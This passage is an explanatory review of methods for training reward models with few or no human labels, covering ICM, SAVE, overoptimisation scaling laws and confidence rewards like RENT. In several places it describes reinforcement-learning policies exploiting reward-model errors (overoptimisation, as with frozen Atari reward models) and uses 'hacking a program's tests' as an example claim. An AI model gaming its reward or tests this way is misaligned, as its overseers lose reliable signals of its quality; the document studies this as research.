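| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The two are practically tied on Multimodal RewardBench but differ by 6.4 points on hallucination, with one clearly better at spotting invented details. Someone choosing by the Multimodal RewardBench average would miss this difference. Another benchmark's category scores did show it, so the result is a stronger argument against relying on one average than against using benchmarks.

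The cause of the difference is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point. The edits CLIP missed may therefore differ from the others in position as well as in what they changed.

Benchmark accuracy also failed to predict which reward model was more useful for best-of-N. Lei Li and colleagues had found a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench accuracy and best-of-N results on exam questions with images, using vision-language models that write out their judgements. Yueying Li and colleagues found no such pattern for their small reward models. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about photos. The most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. Choosing answers with the 8-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 74.0%, but the 2-billion-parameter one reached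 77.6% despite its lower accuracy on the five benchmark categories. Choosing the answer that a 2-billion-parameter model not trained on captions rated most probable reached 76.0%, so it isn't clear that training on captions helped.

Using the edit-trained reward models to choose among 16 image captions worked no better than taking the policy's single default caption. Yet when the researchers added a copy of a caption with one error, such as "blue fence" instead of "red fence", the reward models ranked the original above the copy at least 93% of the time. But the score difference between the original and the copy was small compared with the differences among the policy's real captions, so it seldom determined which caption ranked first.

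### Retraining on the policy's own mistakes

According to the formula, if the rejected examples are the policy's own mistakes, the score should reward avoiding them. The researchers therefore had automatic checkers label the policy's answers, paired right answers with wrong ones for the same prompt, and retrained the reward model on 3,462 of these pairs. For 70% of the pairs, an answer key determined which answer was right.

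The other 30% were captions, which the researchers checked with CHAIR, a program introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). CHAIR lists the objects that a caption mentions and looks for any that aren't in the photo. It uses human labels and human-written captions to determine which objects are present, and covers 80 types of object.

On average, 37.1% of the policy's default captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Using the retrained 2-billion-parameter reward model to choose from 16 captions lowered the rate by 5.1 points, to about 32%. The rate fell by 4.1 points on a second set of captioning prompts when the researchers left that set out of training. Always choosing the best of the 16 captions would have brought the rate below 8%.

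Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, so the most useful reward model for choosing captions was also the least accurate on that benchmark. The paper's abstract says that retraining lowered the score on every reward benchmark, but in the detailed results, accuracy on MMRB2's reasoning questions rose slightly, and a 4-billion-parameter version that continued from the edit-trained weights gained a point on VL-RewardBench.

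CHAIR both labelled the training captions and measured the result, so the improvement shows only that the chosen captions mention fewer objects of those 80 types that are not in the image. They could still get colours or actions wrong, or leave out more of the scene.

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also supports using a policy's own output. It trained a reward model with captions from two captioning models as the rejected examples. Adding handmade errors, such as sentences that stop early or repeat words, made the resulting captions worse on every measure based on human captions.

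The method also worked for generated images, with an object detector as the checker. On 160 difficult prompts, an image chosen at random from 12 passed the check 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a retrained 8-billion-parameter reward model raised this by 5.4 points, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 10.3. Choosing with CLIP, without any of this training, raised it by 3.0 points.

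These tests all involved choosing among finished outputs. When the researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter policy itself, using DPO, the reward signal made little clear difference. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs ranked by an edit-trained reward model and to 41.4% with pairs labelled by the checkers. But it also fell to 41.2% when the researchers chose the preferred caption in each pair at random. The policy that reached 39.0% wrote captions that were 7% shorter, which gave it fewer chances to mention something absent.

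### The human and outside input that remained

No one compared two responses to create the training pairs, but people and other models contributed in several ways.

- People described the photos. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, asked annotators to talk about each image for 60 to 90 seconds, and a language model turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words. The images came from the web, but the captions were commissioned.
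- The researchers decided which words to swap and assumed that the original caption was better than the edited one.
- Qwen3-VL's developers had already tuned it to follow instructions.
- The researchers chose the layer by testing candidates on Multimodal RewardBench, so expert comparisons did influence the reward model. They treat their results on that benchmark as development results, and only VL-RewardBench and MMRB2 as evidence that the method transfers.
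- The checkers depended on answer keys and on people's labels and captions for the photos. This limits checker-based retraining to tasks where someone has already recorded what a correct response must contain, or where another model can detect it.

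## Labels chosen for coherence by the language model itself: ICM

Researchers know which caption is worse when a program changes "red fence" to "blue fence", but they don't know in advance which of two chatbot answers to the same question is worse. SSRM and SER started from some real labels and let a reward model fill in the rest. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses no real labels. Instead, a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant, labels the pairs. A program searches for the set of labels that the model can best predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. These labels are then used to train the reward model.

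*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) presents ICM as a way to supervise future models whose work people can't judge reliably. If a pretrained model has already learned ideas such as truthfulness and helpfulness, training only has to bring them out.

### Scoring a set of labels

ICM turns every task into claims that are either true or false. For preferences, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. To score a set of labels, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. If xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label, then

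mutual predictability = sum over i of ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The researchers started with α at 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels. Under the rules for contradictions, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, and two solutions to a maths problem can't both be correct if they give different answers.

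The paper illustrates the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. The first two claims need opposite labels, as do the last two, leaving four of the sixteen possible sets of labels. The best set is False, True, False, True. A model given labels that rank honesty as more harmless than lying can predict that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests.

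The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the score works with α at 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | α × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
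| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second set reverses every label in the first and is equally consistent. The only basis for preferring the first set is what the model has learned about the meaning of "harmless".

The last set makes no sense but gets the highest score. A model that has just read a run of True labels tends to assign a high probability to another True, and with α at 50 this outweighs four contradictions. The researchers found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

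### The search

Even twenty claims can be labeled in more than a million ways, so ICM can't try them all. It uses a search based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set of labels to avoid getting stuck.

1. Eight randomly chosen claims get random labels, and the program repairs any contradictions.
2. The program picks another claim. It can pick one that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes. It strongly favours unlabelled claims that are logically related to labelled ones.
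3. The claim gets whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the other labelled claims.
4. If this creates a contradiction, the program tries the consistent alternatives and chooses the one with the highest score.
5. If the total score has risen, the change stays. If it has fallen by d, the change stays with probability e^(−d/T).

The number T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. A change that lowers the score by 5 therefore has a 61% chance of being kept at first, but only a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The search begins with only a few random labels because, in preliminary experiments, labelling every claim at random often trapped it in a poor solution, while starting with no labels gave the model too little information about the task.

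*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains that the supervision comes from what the pretrained model has learned about which answers go together. In its example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, but only 17.5% of people choose mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair of answers, even though it isn't the most likely answer to either question. A search for coherence can therefore reject the answer that looks best on its own, which helps only if the model is right about what goes together. The paper's guarantee covers a related method that has some real labels, rather than ICM itself, and it also depends on how closely the pretrained model matches the process that produces the true answers.

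### Results on four tasks

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task, using labels from different sources. The 8B model judged solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K. The 70B model judged pairs of responses from the Alpaca dataset and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out examples.

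| Task | Untrained model | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | The dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The labels in GSM8K and TruthfulQA are the correct answers, and ICM came within about a point of them. Contrast-Consistent Search, an older unsupervised method that looks for a difference between true and false statements in a network's internal activity, reached only 67% and 63%.

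Alpaca has no correct answers. Each training label is one person's choice, and each test label is the majority choice of four people. ICM's labels therefore predicted a group's preference better than individual people's labels did. The lead of 2.5 points is about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Success was still measured against people's choices, and a training set with four votes per pair might have done better than ICM.

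The researchers wanted the fourth task to be one that models do much better than people, so they chose guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators answered correctly about 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% with the correct labels.

The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks because the rule for contradictions on this task used the true labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if both were true or both were false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the listed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. All of these are false, so the rule requires them to share a label, and a model that labels one correctly gets the others right too. The answers also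 conflict with each other, which makes the model less likely to label them all true.

### Which parts of the method matter

Without the rule about contradictions, ICM nearly always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately. When all the initial labels were wrong, the 8B model's accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell only moderately, because the search later corrected many of the mistakes.

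In another ablation, the researchers tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well as ICM's. They made sets of labels with the same number of errors, but placed the errors at random. ICM's labels always worked substantially better as examples in a prompt.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same thing with opinion surveys. The researchers used ICM to infer how people in a given country or political group would answer, then gave a model the inferred answers as examples. On held-out questions from the same surveys, the model was 71.7% accurate for countries and 81.9% for American political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples were real survey answers. With examples that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, the model scored about eight points lower on both. Shi Feng worked on both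 papers, so this isn't a fully independent check.

Labels with coherent errors follow a clearer rule than labels with random errors, though that rule may be slightly wrong. This is an advantage if the rule is close to the right one. Labels from the reward model in the earlier example, which always prefers the longer answer, would be very coherent but follow the wrong rule.

ICM's examples also improved accuracy more for some groups than for others. They made no significant difference for Nigeria or Russia and lowered accuracy for Brazil. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, they did worse than no examples on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues also tried adding human answers for groups the model had little information about. Answers to the questions with the least certain ICM labels helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

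Producing coherent labels may not require ICM's compute-intensive search. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a much simpler method called bootstrapping. The model labels some claims without examples, then uses those labels as examples when it labels more claims, and repeats this once or twice. The researchers took the gap between a model with no labels and one with the correct or human labels, and measured how much of it each method closed.

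| Method | Labels as examples in the prompt | Labels as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping, with contradictions repaired | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Even random labels help, because the examples show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of the accuracy with human-labelled examples, so matching human labels on this task is easy.

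These results fit Mahbub and colleagues' finding, because bootstrapping also predicts each new label from earlier ones and so tends to make labels coherent. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, another person replicating ICM reported that the rule about contradictions and the wording of the task mattered much more than mutual predictability.

Bootstrapping also takes far less computation. Each step of ICM's search rechecks every label collected so far, so doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the computation. ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 claims with the 70B model, whereas the longest version of bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

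Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code, although the developers confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

The simple unsupervised methods also gained less from more data than training on the datasets' own labels did. Going from 2,000 to about 30,000 training examples raised accuracy by roughly 10 points with the datasets' labels. With the unsupervised methods, accuracy in most cases either didn't improve or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. The larger set of real labels probably taught the model something new, whereas its own labels could only bring out what it already knew. The researchers didn't test ICM at this size.

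### Training a Claude assistant

The benchmark tests measured how well models judge answers. The researchers also tested whether ICM's labels could be used to train a good assistant. They took 5,000 pairs from the data used to train Anthropic's commercial models and trained two reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet, one on ICM's labels and one on high-quality human labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

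A pair in this dataset can be thousands of tokens long, so the model can't read all the other labelled pairs at once, and the researchers changed the search to account for this. The model first labels every pair, and a program divides the pairs into groups. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels that group. If two labels conflict, the one with higher confidence stays. This repeats for several rounds, with no annealing and no overall score. The method is quite similar to SSRM's self-training, except that the first labels come from the pretrained model instead of a human-labelled seed.

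A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants' answers to RewardBench's prompts. The assistants scored equally on average. The one trained with ICM's labels scored higher on chat and safety, and learned about 2.5 times as fast on the chat prompts. The one trained with human labels scored higher on maths and code. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better in those two areas, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

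The assistants tied, although the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average on RewardBench than ICM's, which scored 79%. The human-label model had its biggest advantage on difficult chat and maths questions, where it reached 66% and most of the other reward models scored close to chance. ICM was more useful when human labels were scarce. Its reward model trained on 5,000 pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%.

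The judge is a reward model, so people comparing the two assistants might not have called it a tie. Its biases could favour the human-supervised assistant, because Anthropic may have trained the judge on the same kind of human labels as that assistant's reward model. They could also favour the ICM assistant, because the judge is a Claude model and ICM's labels reflect what a pretrained Claude model can predict.

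The first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, from June 2025, used different models and reported a better result. According to its abstract, the reward model and the assistant both outperformed their human-supervised counterparts.

| | June 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Assistants | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
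| Training pairs | Nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20,000 episodes | 250,000 episodes |
| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model | Claude 4 Opus reward model |
| More accurate reward model | ICM, 75.0% to 72.2% | Human labels |
| Better assistant | ICM, winning 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

In the first version, ICM labelled only 6,000 of the pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on those pairs, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the full set. The reward models were also from an older generation than the assistants, which the researchers described in a footnote as an oversight. Neither assistant was close to a commercial product in quality. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

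The two versions differ in too many ways to show exactly why ICM's lead disappeared. But the revised paper also compares models trained on the same 5,000 pairs. In that comparison, ICM slightly beat human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but did not with Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model evidently learned more from good human labels.

### A preference for poems about the sun

The researchers also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. That poem always counted as the better one. ICM labeled the pairs using Llama 3.1 70B, which was told only to judge which poem was better. The labels were no more accurate than chance.

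A preference for poems that mention the sun has nothing to do with what a pretrained model has learned about good poetry, so the labels that fit together best follow some other standard. A few comparisons from the person would have provided evidence of this preference. A written instruction could also have conveyed it, but that would be human input too. Wen and colleagues accept that ICM still needs people to describe the task or write the principles an assistant should follow.

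### Moral judgements

Moral judgements are a harder test than maths because people often disagree about them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four open models. On 2,024 everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. For three of the four, training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels. However, the models trained on ICM's labels started from pretrained versions, while the paper's list of baselines describes those trained on human labels as starting from chat versions, so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

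Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral theories. The table shows accuracy before and after ICM.

| Model | Common-sense morality | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

The utilitarian questions ask which of two similar events is more pleasant. The researchers think models have difficulty weighing consequences. Across ETHICS, training on human labels remained the strongest method, although training on ICM's labels matched it on most tasks.

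ICM also reduced social bias on statements about whether different groups have basic human rights. The average error rate was 12.0% for the pretrained models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% with ICM. This test suits ICM unusually well because it repeats each right for 213 groups and the correct answer is the same for every group, so making the labels consistent also tends to make them correct.

Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model much as in the first version of the Claude experiment. ICM labelled 4,000 of about 199,000 examples, and a reward model based on Mistral labelled the rest. The final reward model was 71% to 75% accurate, slightly less accurate than one trained on human labels. Yet after 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons with the human-supervised policy. The account doesn't identify the judge, so it is hard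 to tell what the policy did better.

### Stress tests

Most of these benchmarks are favourable to ICM, since the pairs are balanced and the most prominent feature is usually the one the researchers want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these advantages. They tested several methods that read a network's internal activity, and they used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. Their results are therefore strong but indirect grounds for caution about ICM.

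In one test, the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to a random solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less salient to the models.

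Another test used politicians' statements, each labeled for its truth and its political leaning. When the prompt asked about truth, bootstrapping still produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. But it avoided a similar mistake with online comments, where most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

The person replicating ICM in the online discussion saw something similar with moral dilemmas. When asked to explain its labels, the system described one group of answers as restraint and self-care and the other as assertiveness and duty. That is a real difference between the two groups, but it doesn't show which answers are right.

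Unbalanced data caused further problems. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, using data in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. None of the methods that learned from this data ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A method trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% with the 8B model. Combining easy labelled data with unsupervised training sometimes helped, but not reliably.

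In the last test in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but most were about equally confident on both. Bootstrapping ended up labelling every politically liberal answer as correct. The researchers warn that failures like this could go unnoticed in real use, because the tasks that most need unsupervised labels have no correct labels to check against.

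## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own answers

ICM labels a fixed set of pairs. During reinforcement learning, however, a policy starts producing answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and it can exploit the reward model's errors, as policies did with the frozen Atari reward models. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system kept retraining the reward model on new human comparisons as the policy changed. SAVE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also keeps retraining the reward model, but on the reward model's own scores for the policy's latest answers.

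### Measuring overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how overoptimisation develops. Tracking a policy's true quality with human raters would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score.

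The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting version. If the starting policy's average gold score is 0, the curves closely fit

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading as the policy moves away from its starting point. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

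Larger proxies and more labelled pairs gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it didn't raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given distance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived a formula that also includes the amount of preference data and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

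Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the policy leaves the range of the proxy's training data, for example by writing much longer answers. New labels should reduce the problem. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, the final gold score would be higher by β × d × ln k under the reinforcement learning formula. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. This calculation, which the researchers did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the gold model labels new answers each time. SAVE, by contrast, gets new answers but no new labels from outside.

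### How SAVE grades the policy's answers

SAVE adds a second output, called the value head, to the reward model. The value head reads only the prompt and predicts the average score that the current policy's answers will get.

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts.
2. The reward model scores every answer, and the program subtracts the value head's prediction for that prompt.
3. Answers too close to the prediction drop out. The rest form an upper group and a lower group, and the program skips any prompt that lacks one of the two.
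4. The reward model trains to score the upper group above the prediction and the lower group below it.
5. The value head trains to predict the average of all 16 scores.
6. The updated reward model scores the same answers again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

Let V be the predicted score and r an answer's actual score. For the upper group, the loss is

upper loss = average over the group of −ln( eʳ / (eⱽ + sum of eʳ over the upper group) )

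and for the lower group it is

lower loss = −ln( eⱽ / (eⱽ + sum of eʳ over the lower group) )

The reward model trains on the sum of the two, with V held fixed. The value head's loss is the squared difference between V and the average score.

Suppose four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and V is 0.9. Since V equals their average, the value head needs no correction yet. The differences from V are 1.1, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.8. The filter loosens during training, so which answers count depends on the stage.

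| Stage of training | Smallest difference accepted | Upper group | Lower group | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.099 | 2.0 | none | prompt skipped |
| One quarter | 0.51 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Halfway onwards | 0 | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.1 | 1.78 |

At the quarter mark, each group has one answer, and the two losses are ordinary Bradley–Terry losses for beating V (0.29) and losing to it (0.37). From halfway on, the filter accepts everything, and the upper loss is 1.03. This loss is lowest when all the answers in the upper group have the same score, so training raises the 1.0 and slightly lowers the 2.0. The reward model learns that both answers are good, but the gap between their scores shrinks. The lower loss, 0.75, lowers both of the other scores.

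This grouping avoids some false comparisons. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the task was to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. "Color cinematography" scored 7.47 and "Color motion-picture photography" scored 7.72, although both are right. A method that always trains the highest-scoring answer against the lowest would widen this gap and teach the reward model to reward differences in wording. SAVE put both answers in the upper group because they scored above the value head's prediction of 5.38.

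### The starting reward model and the benchmark gains

SAVE started with the 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on the 26 million pairs that Liu and colleagues curated with human help. SAVE then graded about 164,000 answers to prompts from UltraFeedback without using that dataset's ratings. The table shows average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks, with answers from two policies.

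| Reward model | Answers from Qwen2.5 3B | Answers from Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Further training on UltraFeedback's labelled pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring answer against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group average in place of the value head | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| SAVE without the filter schedule | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |

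The headline gain of 1.3 points is the best of six results. Wang and colleagues also tried two other reinforcement learning algorithms with each policy, and the averages ranged from 76.4 to 77.3. At 76.4, SAVE only matches further training on the existing labelled pairs. The gain is also not much larger than the uncertainty in measuring the starting model, which averages 76.0 on the six benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' figures and 76.5 in Liu and colleagues' own.

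Scores on five of the benchmarks improved with both policies. The exception was PPE Preference, which consists of about 16,000 human choices between chatbot answers. The starting model scored 68.4% on it, and four of the six SAVE versions scored lower, the lowest at 67.5%. SAVE therefore seems to have made the reward model better at detecting errors and ignoring style, but no better at predicting which answer people would choose.

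The averages make the ablation results look clearer than they are. With Qwen3, about two-thirds of the drop in the average score from removing the filter schedule or freezing the policy comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. Its percentages fit a set of 350 questions, so the differences are only 9 and 11 questions. The drop with the group average is much too large to be noise, but it is puzzling because the value head is trained to predict that same average, so a perfect value head would usually give similar groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that a learned prediction is essential, but they don't test which of its properties matters.

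### Policies trained with SAVE

The researchers also compared policies on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates against GPT-5.2, corrected for length.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 3B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3 4B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen3 4B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 15.4 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 31.9 |
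| Starting reward model | 16.3 | 2.2 | 51.7 | 30.2 |
| Reward model retrained by SAVE during the run | 17.9 | 2.2 | 53.3 | 33.5 |
| Finished SAVE reward model, new policy | 20.2 | 2.6 | 54.2 | 33.9 |

These results are more encouraging than those on the reward-model benchmarks. Qwen3 got worse on Arena-Hard with the starting reward model but improved with SAVE. The finished reward model was also the best of those tested with a new policy, so its improvements weren't specific to the policy that had supplied the answers. Retraining added only three hours to a 26-hour run.

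Less overoptimisation could explain the Arena-Hard result, but the experiments don't establish this. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested only the finished policies and didn't track their quality during training, so we can't tell whether SAVE delays the peak in quality. They leave human preference studies and larger models for future work.

### What a reward model can learn from its own scores

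SAVE trains the reward model on new answers from the policy without collecting new judgements of them. Wang and colleagues argue that these answers are still informative, because training the policy to score highly exposes the reward model's errors. They describe training as a contest in which the policy searches for the reward model's weaknesses and the reward model corrects them.

The proof for SAVE shows that, under three conditions, an update that raises the policy's reward also makes its answers harder for the reward model to score. The update must increase the reward model's average squared error on the policy's answers, SAVE's loss must rise at least in proportion to that error, and the KL penalty must not cancel the effect.

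The second condition is doubtful because the loss measures disagreement with the reward model's own prediction rather than with the truth. Suppose the answer that scored 2.0 is polished but false and deserves 0.2. SAVE puts it in the upper group, and at the quarter mark training raises its score further. If the reward model had overrated it even more, at 3.0, this larger error would have reduced the upper loss from 0.29 to 0.12, so the training signal does not reveal the mistake. Even where the condition holds, the proof shows only that the policy finds difficult answers, not that SAVE grades them correctly.

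If most of SAVE's grades are right, it can still help in the way that self-labelling helped SSRM and SER. The frozen-policy results fit this explanation. When the policy could not learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, SAVE still gained 0.4 points with Qwen2.5, down from 0.7, and 0.5 points with Qwen3, down from 1.3.

Correcting a confident mistake requires evidence from elsewhere, such as the automatic checkers that labelled a policy's mistakes in the image-caption experiments. In SAVE, the only such evidence is what the starting reward model learned from Liu and colleagues' data. SAVE uses a very low learning rate for the reward model because larger updates might disrupt that earlier learning. The low rate probably limits both the damage from wrong grades and the possible gain.

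### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Some methods remove the reward model altogether. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained language models to solve problems by rewarding them for being sure of what they wrote. Their method, RENT, uses entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

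reward = average over the answer's tokens of (sum of p × ln p over all possible tokens)

If the model is split evenly between two tokens, that position contributes −0.69 to the reward. If it gives one of them 99%, the contribution is −0.06, so confident answers receive a higher reward. This method doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers or preferences.

RENT improved all six models on all five benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH-500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The researchers also trained controls with a reward for correct formatting alone, to check that the models weren't just learning to format their answers. RENT beat these controls in 25 of 30 comparisons.

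They also compared RENT with random rewards and with majority voting, which rewards the model's most common answer. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy over the five benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 |
| Random | 52.8 |
| Correct format only | 52.8 |
| Majority vote | 55.9 |
| Confidence (RENT) | 57.7 |

Random rewards and format rewards did equally well, and each produced about a third of RENT's gain. RENT's lead over majority voting came entirely from the 30 AIME problems. On the other four benchmarks, majority voting was ahead by about 0.1 points.

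RENT trained the models on the test questions, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. This is legitimate, since someone with a batch of hard problems may want a model to adapt to them, but the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new problems. On GSM8K, which has separate training problems, five of the six models gained 1.1 points or less, and RENT beat the format control for only three. Most of these models had little room to improve on GSM8K. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong, and that RENT could then fail catastrophically.

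### When confidence training collapses

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three confidence rewards on 7,500 maths problems. The untuned base models usually improved for about 20 training steps, then declined, sometimes to below their starting accuracy. Most of the early gain came from following the required format. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders a step. A model tends to be unsure what comes next at these points, so a reward for confidence discourages them. Models already tuned to follow instructions improved little.

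He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern mathematically. Under majority voting with a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy after one round multiplies the odds of each problem's majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the majority answer starts at 40%, its probability rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but less far. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the probability of a wrong majority answer also approaches 1. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable.

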